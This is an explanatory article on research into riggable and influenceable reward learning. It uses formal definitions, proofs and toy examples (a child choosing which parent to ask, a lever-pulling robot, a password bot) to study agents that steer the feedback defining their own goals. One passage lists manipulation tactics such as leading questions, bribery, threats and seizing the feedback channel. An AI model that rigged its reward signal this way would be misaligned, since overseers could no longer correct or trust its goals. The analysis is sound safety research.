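# Riggable and Influenceable Reward Learning

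## What is a reward learning process, and why is learning online a problem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A reward function calculates this reward as a number, based on what the agent has done and seen. Good reward functions are hard to write. A designer usually starts with a simple stand-in for the real goal, sees the agent find a way to score well without achieving that goal, and then patches the function, often more than once. Many researchers therefore let the agent learn its reward function from people, for instance by watching them or asking them questions.

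Usually an agent learns a reward function first and optimises it afterwards. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies agents that do both at the same time. An agent that learns online acts on what it has learnt so far about its goal, and its actions affect what it learns next, so it may be able to steer the learning. The paper calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change what it should expect to learn, and *influenceable* if what the agent learns depends on anything besides outside facts it can't control.

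### The notation

An agent interacts with its environment for a fixed number of rounds, $n$. In each round, the agent takes an action $a$ and then receives an observation $o$. A *history*, $h_m$, is the sequence of actions and observations from the first $m$ rounds, $a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \ldots a_m o_m$. A *complete history*, $h_n$, covers all $n$ rounds.

Two rules generate the history. The agent's *policy*, $\pi$, sets the probability of each next action given the history so far, $P(a \mid h_m, \pi)$. The *environment*, $\mu$, sets the probability of each next observation given that history and the agent's action, $P(o \mid h_m a, \mu)$. The probability of a whole history is the product of these terms, one pair for each round, and the agent controls only the policy terms.

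The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts from a *prior*, $\xi$, which spreads probability over a set of candidate environments, and it updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi) \;\propto\; P(\mu \mid \xi) \times P(h_m \mid \mu)$$

Here $P(h_m \mid \mu)$ is the probability that environment $\mu$ would return these observations in response to these actions. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The agent calculates the product for every candidate environment, then scales the results so they add up to 1. With a prior and a policy, the agent can calculate how likely any complete history is given the history so far, which the paper writes as $P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)$.

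A *reward function* $R$ assigns one number to each complete history. (Textbooks more often hand out reward step by step and call the total the return; the results carry over.) A *reward learning process*, $\rho$, assigns to each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

A reward learning process takes everything the agent has done and seen and assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. The definition requires nothing else, so it covers every procedure that people would call reward learning, but also some that nobody would call learning. Armstrong gives an example in an April 2018 post, *Reward function learning: the value function*. A household robot can cook or wash. A lever in one room sets its reward function to cooking, a lever in another room sets it to washing, and the robot can reach both. The rule "the correct reward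 function is the one on the lever the robot touched last" meets the definition.

### A child asks its parents

The 2020 paper's running example has only one round. A child wonders whether to become a banker or a doctor and can ask one parent, so the possible actions are M (ask the mother) and F (ask the father). The possible observations are the answers B (banker) and D (doctor). That makes four possible histories: MB, MD, FB and FD.

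Of the two candidate reward functions, $R_B$ rewards a banking career and $R_D$ a medical one. Armstrong and colleagues suppose that reward is easier to earn in banking, so they set $R_B$ to 10 and $R_D$ to 1 on every history. The model doesn't include the career itself, so these numbers represent how well the child could expect to do under each reward function.

The child takes the first answer as final. After MB or FB the process $\rho$ gives probability 1 to $R_B$, and after MD or FD it gives probability 1 to $R_D$. What the parents would say depends on the world the child lives in, and there are four of these, with the mother's answer always first:

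| World | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| BB | learns $R_B$, worth 10 | learns $R_B$, worth 10 |
| BD | learns $R_B$, worth 10 | learns $R_D$, worth 1 |
| DB | learns $R_D$, worth 1 | learns $R_B$, worth 10 |
| DD | learns $R_D$, worth 1 | learns $R_D$, worth 1 |

The learning process is the same in all four rows. Whether it behaves well depends on the prior, which is the probability the child assigns to each row before asking.

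### The value of a policy

An agent with one known reward function ranks policies by the reward it can expect from them. What should an agent do that will only find out later which reward function is the right one? The paper's answer is to count the reward by whichever function it has learnt at the end. The value of a policy is then

$$V(h_m, \rho, \pi, \xi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

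This is an average over complete histories, weighted by how likely the policy makes each one. Each history's value is the average of its scores under the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probability that $\rho$ gives to each function after that same history.

In the formula, the policy affects only how likely each history is. But the history determines both how well the agent did according to each reward function, through $R(h_n)$, and how much weight each reward function gets, through $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. So a policy can gain value by doing better on a given reward function or by ending up with a reward function that is easier to do well on, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

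In the parents example, only the second way is available, since each reward function gives the same reward on every history. Let $p$ be the probability that the chosen parent will answer "banker". The expected reward from asking that parent is $10p + 1(1-p)$, or $1 + 9p$. The best policy is therefore to ask whichever parent is more likely to say "banker", regardless of which parent gives better advice. A child who knows that it lives in world BD gets 10 from asking its mother and 1 from asking its father, so it asks its mother. It asks sincerely, without lying to anyone or pressuring her, and follows her sincere answer, but it has still picked its own career.

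The value above is also the expectation of a single reward function, $R^\rho$, which is fixed from the start. For each complete history $h_n$, $R^\rho(h_n)$ is the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by the probabilities that $\rho$ gives them. An agent that maximises the value of a learning process therefore behaves like an agent with one fixed goal, under which it earns reward for having been told the convenient thing. Armstrong remarks that in his lever-pulling robot example, $\rho$ seems less like learning than like part of the reward.

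A better formula might remove this incentive, so Armstrong tries the obvious substitutes in the 2018 post. The robot starts in the middle of a small grid. Two pizzas are one square north of it, and cooking them earns 1 under the cooking reward function. A mud splatter is one square south, and cleaning it earns 1/2 under the washing reward function. The washing lever is one square west of the start, and the cooking lever is two squares east. Each turn subtracts 1/20 from the reward, except the turn that ends the run.

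Suppose the robot counts only future reward. At the start, its best plan is to cook, walk to the cooking lever, and stop, for a total of 0.8. Once it has cooked, the pizzas are in the past, so it no longer has a reason to go to the lever. It may now prefer to go west, set its reward function to washing, and clean up the mud. Under the washing reward function the pizzas count for nothing, so the total is 0.25. The robot followed the plan that looked best at each step, but it ended with far less reward than its original plan would have earned.

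The robot could instead judge each moment by the reward function it holds at that moment. This rule is consistent over time, but under it the robot sets its reward function to cooking, cooks, sets it to washing, and washes, which earns it 1.05. A third rule, under which the robot judges the future by its present estimate, gives it a reason to resist learning anything. None of these rules improves on the formula that scores everything by the reward function the agent has learned by the end. Armstrong defends that formula because it keeps the agent in agreement with its later self, but even this formula sends the robot across the grid to the cooking lever after the cooking is done, just so that the cooking will count.

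### Learning first, optimising afterwards

Separating the two stages removes the second route to value. Suppose a relative asks the mother beforehand, writes down "doctor", and hands the child the note. The child now has a single reward function, $R_D$, and no policy can change the note, so the child can only pursue $R_D$ well. The relative's choice of whom to ask affected what the child learned, but the relative did not make that choice to collect the reward.

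Learning online is useful because a reward function fixed in advance stays wrong if it was wrong to begin with. Armstrong and colleagues note that a person in the loop while the agent is running can correct the reward function as the agent discovers ways to exploit it. But the person's feedback then becomes something for the agent to optimise.

Armstrong describes the change as a move from a list that the agent can only read to one that it can also write on. Designers can easily make this move without noticing, as in an example from his May 2018 post, *Rigging is a form of wireheading*. A bot grants users access if they type the right password. To make it more useful, its designers let it approach users and ask for the password. But a bot that can talk to users can also tell them the password, and if it is rewarded for granting access to people who type it correctly, it gets the most reward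 by telling everyone.

A capable agent would have subtler methods. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) lists some that require only questions and answers. The agent could choose whom to ask, or ask people when they are tired. It could phrase a question ambiguously, or first pose hypothetical cases that tend to lead to the answer it is seeking. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the channel and supply the answers itself. Armstrong adds that starting the agent with no values would not solve the problem, because it would then have no motive to do anything, including learn.

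The argument in the 2020 paper assumes that the agent knows how its learning process works and can calculate the probabilities in the formula. In 2018, a reader of Armstrong's posts objected that manipulation is a serious worry only if the agent models how its actions affect the feedback it will get, and proposed an architecture that separates acting from value learning. The objection is fair for deliberate steering. But trial and error can also reinforce a habit that happens to steer learning toward easily satisfied goals, even if the agent has no model of why the habit works, and the 2020 paper acknowledges that an agent might exploit human biases by accident.

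### From "cake or death" to the 2020 paper

The idea of an agent that is unsure of its own goal predates the worry about steering. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions (which play the part of reward functions here) and a probability for each that depends on the agent's interactions so far. According to LessWrong's *Value learning* entry, he offered this as an alternative to plain reinforcement learning, which he expected to pursue particular rewards at the expense of what people value. His agent weights each possible future by its probability and by the utility functions that would hold if it came about. This is the value formula above in different notation, so Dewey's proposal already left room for the agent to steer what it learns.

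Armstrong illustrated the problem in *Cake, or death!*, posted on LessWrong by October 2012. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and before doing either it can ask its programmer, without penalty, which it should value. In the naive version, the agent judges its future acts by its present values. If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths, which it now values at half of 3, or 1.5. If it asks, it will either make one cake (now worth 0.5) or cause three deaths (now worth 1.5), for an average of 1. So it does not ask. The fix is to judge each outcome by the values the agent will hold when it gets there. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks.

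A harder version of the problem remains after this repair. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer would say "cake". Asking now leads for certain to one cake, worth 1, while keeping quiet is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values change when it hears the answer, not when it predicts it. So the agent keeps quiet, and is in the same position as the child. Armstrong proposed requiring that no action change the probability the agent expects to assign later to any utility function. He modelled this on conservation of expected evidence, the rule that one's present belief must equal the expected average of one's later beliefs.

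One reader replied that the puzzle seems to disappear if a "possible world" includes what the programmer *would* say if asked, whether or not anyone asks. The 2020 paper's environments are possible worlds in this sense, as the table of parents' answers shows.

The requirement also proved too weak. In the 2015 paper, and before that in *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death* (2014), Armstrong considered statements that mix facts with values. Suppose an agent can make either cake or death, and can make three of the easy option or one of the hard option, but doesn't yet know which is which. It will find out before it has to act, and it expects a value of 1.5 from making the easy one. If a reliable source is about to announce that the *hard* option is the moral one, the agent's expected value drops to 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet cake and death each keep a probability of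 one half throughout, so the requirement is still met. Armstrong therefore strengthened the requirement so that it must hold conditional on any fact.

Several posts in 2017 and 2018 recast these ideas for reinforcement learning. Armstrong's *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* (2017) replaced utility functions with rewards. When asked what was new in the formalism, he answered that it added nothing and that he had included it for the intended readers. In February 2018, his *Why we want unbiased learning processes* still called a process "biased" if the expected probability of some reward function depends on the agent's policy. In April, his *Reward function learning: the learning process* used "riggable" instead, because "bias" already had too many other meanings.

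The April posts let $\rho$ depend on the agent's policy as well as its history. Armstrong's reason was that if an agent is certain to walk east, and certain to learn $R$ when it does, it should arguably believe in $R$ already. The 2020 paper drops the dependence on policy and defines $\rho$ on complete histories alone, so a policy can affect learning only through the agent's actions and observations.

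## When is a learning process riggable, and what does the agent then do?

A child who asks whichever parent is more likely to say "banker" gains by ending up with a reward function that is easier to satisfy. To rule this out without forbidding questions, Armstrong and colleagues compare what the agent should expect to learn under each policy. If the expectation is the same under every policy, the agent has nothing to gain from steering what it learns.

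### The definition

The comparison uses averages of whole reward functions. Such averages make sense because a weighted average of two reward functions is again a rule that gives every complete history a number. After a complete history $h_n$, the learning process $\rho$ leaves the agent with a probability for each candidate, and the *expected reward function* is

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

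A child who ended up undecided, with probability 1/2 on each career, would have the expected reward function $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$, which assigns every history a reward of 5.5.

Partway through, the agent doesn't yet know which complete history it will end up with, so it has to average over those too. In Definition 3 of the 2020 paper, a learning process $\rho$ is *unriggable* for the prior $\xi$ if, at every history $h_m$, the sum

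$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise $\rho$ is *riggable* for $\xi$. (Everitt and Hutter's "feedback tampering incentive" is a near-equivalent name.)

The sum looks like the value formula, except that it doesn't use each reward function to score the history that led to it. How easy a reward function is to satisfy therefore makes no difference. The sum shows only which reward function the agent should expect to end up with.

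We compare expected reward functions rather than full probabilities because two distributions with the same average are equivalent once the agent has nothing more to learn about which function is right, according to *Probabilities, weights, sums: pretty much the same for reward functions* (2020). For example, an agent split evenly between $R_B$ and $R_D$ ranks its options exactly as an agent certain of $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ would.

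### Looking at a coin and setting it

Armstrong's simplest illustration is in *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), a post that introduces the paper. Someone has tossed a coin, and the agent hasn't seen how it landed. The right reward function is $R_H$ if the coin shows heads and $R_T$ if it shows tails.

If the agent looks at the coin, it will become certain of one reward function, with an even chance of either, so its expected reward function is $\tfrac12 R_H + \tfrac12 R_T$. The expected reward function is the same if it doesn't look, because it stays evenly split between the two. Looking is learning, since the agent can choose how much it finds out but can't make either answer more likely. If it can also place the coin heads up, it can make $R_H$ certain, which is rigging.

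The principle behind this is conservation of expected evidence, on which Armstrong had already modelled his requirement for the cake-or-death agent. The LessWrong post *Conservation of Expected Evidence* concludes from it that you may as well relax while you wait for the evidence, but that reason to relax doesn't apply to an agent that can set the coin.

The rule is harder to apply when the agent's own actions produce the evidence. To average over its later beliefs, the agent needs a probability for each possible event, but it has no settled probability for "I set the coin to heads" while it is still deciding whether to do so. Definition 3 avoids this problem by taking the average separately for each policy and requiring all the averages to be equal.

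The averages must agree at every history because the agent can choose again at every step. Suppose the agent looks at the coin in the first round and may turn it over in the second, and the face showing at the end decides the reward function. "Always leave it" and "always turn it over" both give an even split from the start, so comparing only those two policies doesn't expose the problem. But once the agent has seen tails, it can get $R_T$ by leaving the coin or $R_H$ by turning it over. Comparing *all* policies from the start would also catch this, because "turn it over only if it shows tails" always leads to $R_H$, and it would catch the same problem at any other history the agent can reach. Checking each history separately also shows where the agent can steer the outcome.

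If the process passes the test, the agent also has a well-defined expected reward function before the end, which Armstrong and colleagues write as $e_\rho(h_m, \xi)$. For any next action $a$,

$$e_\rho(h_m, \xi) = \sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m a o, \xi)$$

A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale. The equation is again conservation of expected evidence, and it holds for each action separately. A riggable process may have no single present expectation to put on the left side of the equation, because what the agent should expect depends on which action it is about to take.

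A procedure can seem careful and still be riggable. Armstrong borrows the riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. It must work out which guard is honest and, once it is 99% sure, ask him and take his answer as the truth. Suppose it is 98% sure that the red guard is honest, he is likely to say "cake", and death would be much easier to provide. The AI then does best to stop investigating, because one more piece of evidence would commit it to cake. If it is powerful enough, it could instead force the honest guard to say "death" before it becomes sure of him. Armstrong's alternative is for the AI to immediately ask a guard chosen at random and believe him. The AI may end up believing the liar, but it has no chance to influence which answer it gets.

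In the discussion under Armstrong's April 2018 post *Reward function learning*, a reader argued that a sensible agent wouldn't bother to ask a question if it could predict the reply, because asking would give it little information. Armstrong answered that this is the whole problem when a programmer has made "ask a human" count as an endorsement of a plan rather than a way to find something out. The agent then asks to get the endorsement, even though it already knows the answer. The same reader suggested an AI that could never expect any sequence of questions to raise or lower its score for an outcome on average. Armstrong replied that this was exactly his definition of an unriggable process.

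### Choosing a career by choosing a parent

The child who can ask one parent acts only once, so the empty history is the only one that needs checking. Write $p(BD)$ for the prior probability of the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and likewise for the other three. The mother says "banker" in worlds BB and BD, the father in BB and DB:

$$P(\text{banker} \mid \text{ask mother}) = p(BB) + p(BD)$$

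$$P(\text{banker} \mid \text{ask father}) = p(BB) + p(DB)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

$$P(\text{banker} \mid \text{ask mother}) - P(\text{banker} \mid \text{ask father}) = p(BD) - p(DB)$$

The process is therefore unriggable exactly when $p(BD) = p(DB)$. Worlds in which the parents agree don't affect this condition, because the child hears the same answer from either parent. Choosing a parent at random adds no further condition, because the resulting expectation is a weighted average of the expectations from asking each parent.

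Parents who are certain to agree pass the test because both probabilities are zero. Parents whose four possible pairs of answers are equally likely also pass. In that case, the choice of which parent to ask can still decide the child's career in a particular world, but the child does not know in which direction.

The size of the difference also determines how much the child can gain. Asking a parent who says "banker" with probability $p$ is worth $1 + 9p$ to the child, so choosing the parent more likely to say it adds 9 times the gap between $p(BD)$ and $p(DB)$. If those are 0.3 and 0.1, the gain is 1.8. A small gap may be tolerable. In 2018 Armstrong wrote that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other good qualities, and he suggested research on how to measure and control it.

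The gap is largest when the child is certain that it lives in world BD. It then knows how each parent will answer, so it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues remark that $\rho$ is not really a learning process for this prior.

### Losing by every reward function

So far the child may have chosen the wrong career, but asking the mother has carried no penalty under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues then modify the example so that asking her carries a penalty of 1 under both. The child still knows that it is in world BD.

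| | Reward by $R_B$ | Reward by $R_D$ | What the child learns | What the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

The child still asks its mother, since it expects a reward of 9 from asking her and 1 from asking its father. Yet whichever career is right for the child, asking its father would score one point more (10 against 9 by the banker's reward function, 1 against 0 by the doctor's). The child would make the same choice at any penalty below 9.

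Under Definition 5 in the paper, one policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* to another at some history if every outcome it could lead to from there is worse than every outcome the other could lead to, according to every reward function in the *image* of $\rho$. The image contains each reward function to which $\rho$ gives a nonzero probability after some complete history. This condition is demanding, since doing worse on average, or according to most of the reward functions in the image, isn't enough.

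The lever-pulling robot of 2018 falls into the same trap. The plan it values most, which ends with a walk to the cooking lever, earns 0.8. Cooking and stopping at once would be better under both reward functions. The robot would earn 0.95 rather than 0.8 under the cooking function, and would lose 0.05 rather than 0.2 on wasted steps under the washing function. But a robot that hasn't touched a lever gives the two functions equal weight, so it values cooking and stopping at only 0.45 and takes the walk.

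### What an unriggable process guarantees

If $\rho$ is unriggable, a policy that maximises the value of $\rho$ never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy (Proposition 6 of the paper).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy, $\pi^\rho$, sacrifices reward with certainty to some policy $\pi$ from history $h_m$ onwards. For any reward function $R$, let $\text{low}(R)$ be the worst score $\pi$ could get under $R$, and $\text{high}(R)$ the best score $\pi^\rho$ could get. By assumption, $\text{low}(R)$ is greater than $\text{high}(R)$ for every candidate $R$.

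The same must hold for mixtures of candidates, because the agent may end up undecided. The worst score by a mixture is at least the mixture of the worst scores, with equality only if one history is the worst by every candidate in the mixture, so $\text{low}$ is concave. Likewise, the best score by a mixture is at most the mixture of the best scores, so $\text{high}$ is convex. Because $\text{low}$ is concave and lies strictly above the convex function $\text{high}$, an affine function $g$ fits between them. Affine means that $g$ of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of $g$ at the candidates in it.

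Now write $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the average over the complete histories that policy $\pi$ might produce from $h_m$. The value of $\pi$ is the average score of each history by its own expected reward function, so

$$V(\pi) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{low}(e_\rho)] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[g(e_\rho)] \;=\; g(\mathbb{E}_\pi[e_\rho])$$

and, by the same steps on the other side,

$$V(\pi^\rho) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\rho}[\text{high}(e_\rho)] \;<\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\rho}[g(e_\rho)] \;=\; g(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\rho}[e_\rho])$$

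Because $\rho$ is unriggable, both policies have the same expected reward function, and the two right-hand ends are equal. So $V(\pi)$ is greater than $V(\pi^\rho)$, which is impossible if $\pi^\rho$ is the best policy.

The child's trick fails at the last step. With $p(BD) = p(DB)$, each parent offers the same chance of hearing "banker", so the child gains nothing by accepting a penalty to ask its mother, and it asks its father. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposition a "mild positive". They are right not to claim more, because an agent can avoid a certain loss according to every candidate reward function and still end up pursuing the wrong one.

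Unriggability also has practical benefits. If the process is unriggable, Armstrong's 2018 robot ranks its options the same way whether it counts only future reward, judges each moment by the reward function it holds at the time, or scores the whole run at the end. Suppose the levers are replaced by an owner who has already decided between cooking and washing, and who will tell the robot if it comes to him. The robot thinks each equally likely and cooks first. It may later learn that the pizzas were worth 1 or that they were worth nothing, but the average is 1/2 and none of its actions can change that. It can therefore count a reward of 1/2 for the cooking immediately, and it has no reason to walk anywhere just to justify having cooked. Armstrong adds that such an agent can use Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimate of an action's worth soon after taking the action, whereas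 with a riggable process the robot has to wait until the end of the run to find out what the cooking earned.

### Relabelling the rewards

A riggable process does not always lead to certain loss. In the original parents example, which has no penalty, $R_B$ assigns the same reward to asking the mother as to asking the father, and so does $R_D$. The child therefore rigs its career without sacrificing anything. The loss appeared only when Armstrong and colleagues changed the rewards that these functions assign.

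A change of this kind is called a *relabelling*. It changes the reward function that a name stands for, but not the evidence or the conclusions drawn from it, so "banker" still leads to the banker's reward function. A relabelling $\sigma$ must be affine, which means that it turns a mixture of two reward functions into the same mixture of their replacements. For example, a relabelling could subtract 1 from every reward function whenever the child asks its mother.

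A process $\rho$ is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty (Theorem 7). The "if" direction follows from Proposition 6. Relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable, because affine maps commute with averaging, so the best policy for the relabelled process never makes such a sacrifice.

For the other direction, Armstrong and colleagues build a relabelling that does the damage:

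1. Take the longest history $h_m$ at which two policies still lead to different expected reward functions. The two policies must choose different actions there, $a$ and $a'$. If they chose the same one, the difference would have to arise later, and $h_m$ would not be the longest.
2. Call the expected reward function $R_1$ after $a$ and $R_2$ after $a'$. Nothing the agent does later can change either of them.
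3. Relabel every candidate as a reward function of one simple shape. It pays $x$ if the agent reaches $h_m$ and takes $a$, pays $x + 1$ if the agent reaches $h_m$ and takes $a'$, and pays 0 otherwise. The number $x$ depends on the candidate, and the relabelling gives $R_1$ an $x$ of 1 and $R_2$ an $x$ of −1.
4. An agent that takes $a$ expects an $x$ of 1 and earns 1. An agent that takes $a'$ expects an $x$ of −1 and earns −1 + 1 = 0. Any other course also earns 0.

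So the best policy steers towards $h_m$ and takes $a$, although every relabelled reward function would have given exactly 1 more for $a'$. For the child in world BD, the relabelled banker function gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, while the relabelled doctor function gives −1 and 0. The child asks its mother, becomes a banker, and gets a reward of 1. It never gets the 2, because asking its father would make it a doctor.

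The paper describes a relabelling as injective, meaning that different reward functions stay different, but the map in the proof may not be. It sends all the candidates to a single line, and when there are three or more, some may land on the same point. Adding a suitably small multiple of the original function to each relabelled one makes the map injective, and the margins in the proof are wide enough that it still works.

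The theorem shows that any riggable learning process can lead to certain loss under some rewards. Those rewards may be nothing like the ones a system's designers chose, so a given riggable system won't necessarily suffer such a loss. But its safety depends on its rewards and can't be guaranteed by the learning process alone. A designer who later adds a penalty to one action, as in the parents example, may make the system unsafe without changing the learning process.

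### The forum bot and its password

A small change can make a learning process riggable. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, Armstrong describes a bot that should ask users for their password, and at first he lets it send only one fixed message, a request for the password. The process becomes riggable when he lets the bot send any message, and the bot ends up telling users the password it should be asking for.

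Suppose a share $q$ of users know the password, and the bot keeps its estimate at $q$ for anyone who hasn't typed anything. While the bot can only check and ask, its expected estimate that a given user has a right to enter is $q$ whatever it does, even though asking settles the question for that user. Once the bot can write freely, it can send the password to everybody and raise the expected estimate to 1. The process becomes riggable because the bot has gained a new action, while the rule for judging users stays the same.

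Armstrong calls this a form of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the signal that measures its success instead of doing the task. One commenter saw a simpler fault, that knowing the password is a poor stand-in for having the owner's authorisation. A bot rewarded for admitting authorised people would be harder to fool, though also harder to build. That is true, but the password test worked well enough as long as the bot could not give the password away, so a designer who checked the test before extending the bot's powers would have found nothing wrong with it.

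### One compound reward function

It is tempting to look for rigging in what an agent does, for instance by watching for pointless questions or for answers that always turn out to be convenient. This can't settle the matter, because the agent is also maximising the fixed reward function $R^\rho$. For the child who pays a penalty for asking its mother, that function pays:

- 10 for hearing "banker" from the father
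- 9 for hearing "banker" from the mother
- 1 for hearing "doctor" from the father
- 0 for hearing "doctor" from the mother

A second child could have this compound reward function from birth and never learn another. It values every policy exactly as the first child does, so it makes the same choices in the same worlds, including asking its mother in world BD. But its learning process is unriggable, because it returns the same reward function whatever policy the child follows. The second child also sacrifices nothing, because the compound function is the only one in the image of its learning process, and 9 is the best result available by that function. The first child loses out only by the standards of $R_B$ and $R_D$, the functions it was supposed to be choosing between.

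People can be in the same position. A canvasser hired to collect signatures and a pollster paid more for each "yes" might knock on the same doors and give the same speech. Giving that speech is the canvasser's job, but it rigs the pollster's results, and an observer can tell the two apart only by knowing that the pollster was meant to find out what people already thought. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that nobody can deduce from $R^\rho$ whether $\rho$ is riggable. They therefore assess the learning process itself, without judging whether the agent's reward function or behaviour is flawed.

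## Why can an unriggable process still be influenced?

Unriggability is a condition on an average, which can stay the same while individual cases change. Suppose a child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. It can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask, but if its parents disagree, that choice still decides its career. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, under which the environment determines the right reward function and the agent's actions can only help it find out which one that is.

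### Learning a fact about the environment

Let $\eta$ (the Greek letter eta) be a rule that gives each environment a probability distribution over reward functions, $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$. In the simplest case, $\eta$ picks out one reward function for each environment. The agent can't apply $\eta$ directly, because it doesn't know which environment it is in. But it has beliefs about this, which it updates by Bayes' rule, and it can average over them:

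$$P(R \mid h_n, \eta, \xi) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The result is a probability for each reward function after each complete history, so this formula defines a learning process. In Definition 2, Armstrong and colleagues call a process $\rho$ *uninfluenceable* for the prior $\xi$ if some $\eta$ reproduces it, meaning that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = P(R \mid h_n, \eta, \xi)$$

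for every reward function $R$ and every complete history $h_n$. If no $\eta$ does so, the process is *influenceable*.

Suppose a child's parents always agree. The child's prior gives probability 1/2 to world BB, where both would say "banker", and 1/2 to world DD, where both would say "doctor". Let $\eta$ assign $R_B$ to BB and $R_D$ to DD. If either parent says "banker", the child can rule out DD, so $\eta$ gives $R_B$ with certainty. The process $\rho$ also gives $R_B$, because the child takes the first answer as final. The same holds for "doctor", so the process is uninfluenceable, and the world the child is in determines its career before it asks either parent.

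The definition requires only that a suitable $\eta$ exists, so nobody has to program it into the agent. Existence is enough because the agent then updates as it would if it were learning about something beyond its control. *Reward function learning*, which gives an earlier version of the definition, describes such a process as one that merely encodes ignorance about the environment's hidden variables.

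Armstrong and colleagues also show the difference with two causal graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. In the graph for a general learning process, arrows run from the policy to the actions and from the environment to the observations. The actions and observations make up the history, and an arrow runs from the complete history to the reward function, with $\rho$ setting the probabilities. The graph therefore has a path from the policy to the reward function through the history.

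In the graph for an uninfluenceable process, an arrow runs directly from the environment to the reward function, with $\eta$ setting the probabilities, and no arrow runs from the history to the reward function. The history still affects the final reward, which depends on what the agent did. The agent's *estimate* of the reward function also changes as it observes more, but nothing it does can change the reward function it is estimating.

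### Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable

The proof takes three lines. Choose any history $h_m$, any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$. With $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ again standing for the average over the complete histories that $\pi$ might produce from $h_m$, the probability that the agent should expect to give $R$ at the end is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\big]
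&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{\mu} P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)\, P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\Big] \\
&= \sum_{\mu} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)\big]\, P(R \mid \eta, \mu) \\
&= \sum_{\mu} P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)\, P(R \mid \eta, \mu)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line substitutes the definition of an uninfluenceable process, and the second moves the average inside the sum. The third applies conservation of expected evidence to the agent's beliefs about its environment. Conservation holds under every policy because the agent chooses each action based only on the history, so the choice gives it no new information about the environment.

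The policy $\pi$ doesn't appear in the third line, so the expected probability of $R$ is the same whatever the agent does. Since this is true of every $R$, the expected reward function can't depend on the policy either, and the process is unriggable.

The proof shows slightly more than it needs to. Under Definition 3, a process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions stays the same whatever the agent does. An uninfluenceable process also keeps the expected probability of each reward function the same.

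### Parents who might disagree

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a prior that gives each of the four parent worlds probability 1/4. The process is unriggable for this prior because $p(BD) = p(DB)$.

Suppose that some $\eta$ reproduces it. What would this $\eta$ have to assign to world BD, where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor"?

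1. Suppose the child asks its mother and hears "banker". Worlds BB and BD remain, and they are equally likely. The learning process gives $R_B$ probability 1, so

$$\tfrac12 P(R_B \mid \eta, BB) + \tfrac12 P(R_B \mid \eta, BD) = 1$$

   No probability is greater than 1, so both of these must equal 1. In particular, $\eta$ must assign $R_B$ to world BD.

2. Suppose instead that the child asks its father and hears "doctor". Worlds BD and DD remain, again equally likely, and the learning process gives $R_D$ probability 1. By the same reasoning, $\eta$ must assign $R_D$ to world BD.

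Both can't be true, so no such $\eta$ exists and the process is influenceable. In world BD, each parent has a definite opinion that the child would learn correctly by asking, but neither career is the right one until the child has chosen whom to ask.

The process is uninfluenceable exactly when $p(BD)$ and $p(DB)$ are both zero, as noted in a footnote to *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, whereas unriggability requires only that they be equal. If world BD has nonzero probability, both of the histories in the proof can occur, and they require contradictory values of $\eta$. World DB leads to the same contradiction. If neither world is possible, the parents always agree, and the $\eta$ for agreeing parents works.

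| The child's prior | $p(BB)$ | $p(BD)$ | $p(DB)$ | $p(DD)$ | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents always agree | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| All four worlds are equally likely | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes | No |
| The parents always disagree | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Yes | No |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

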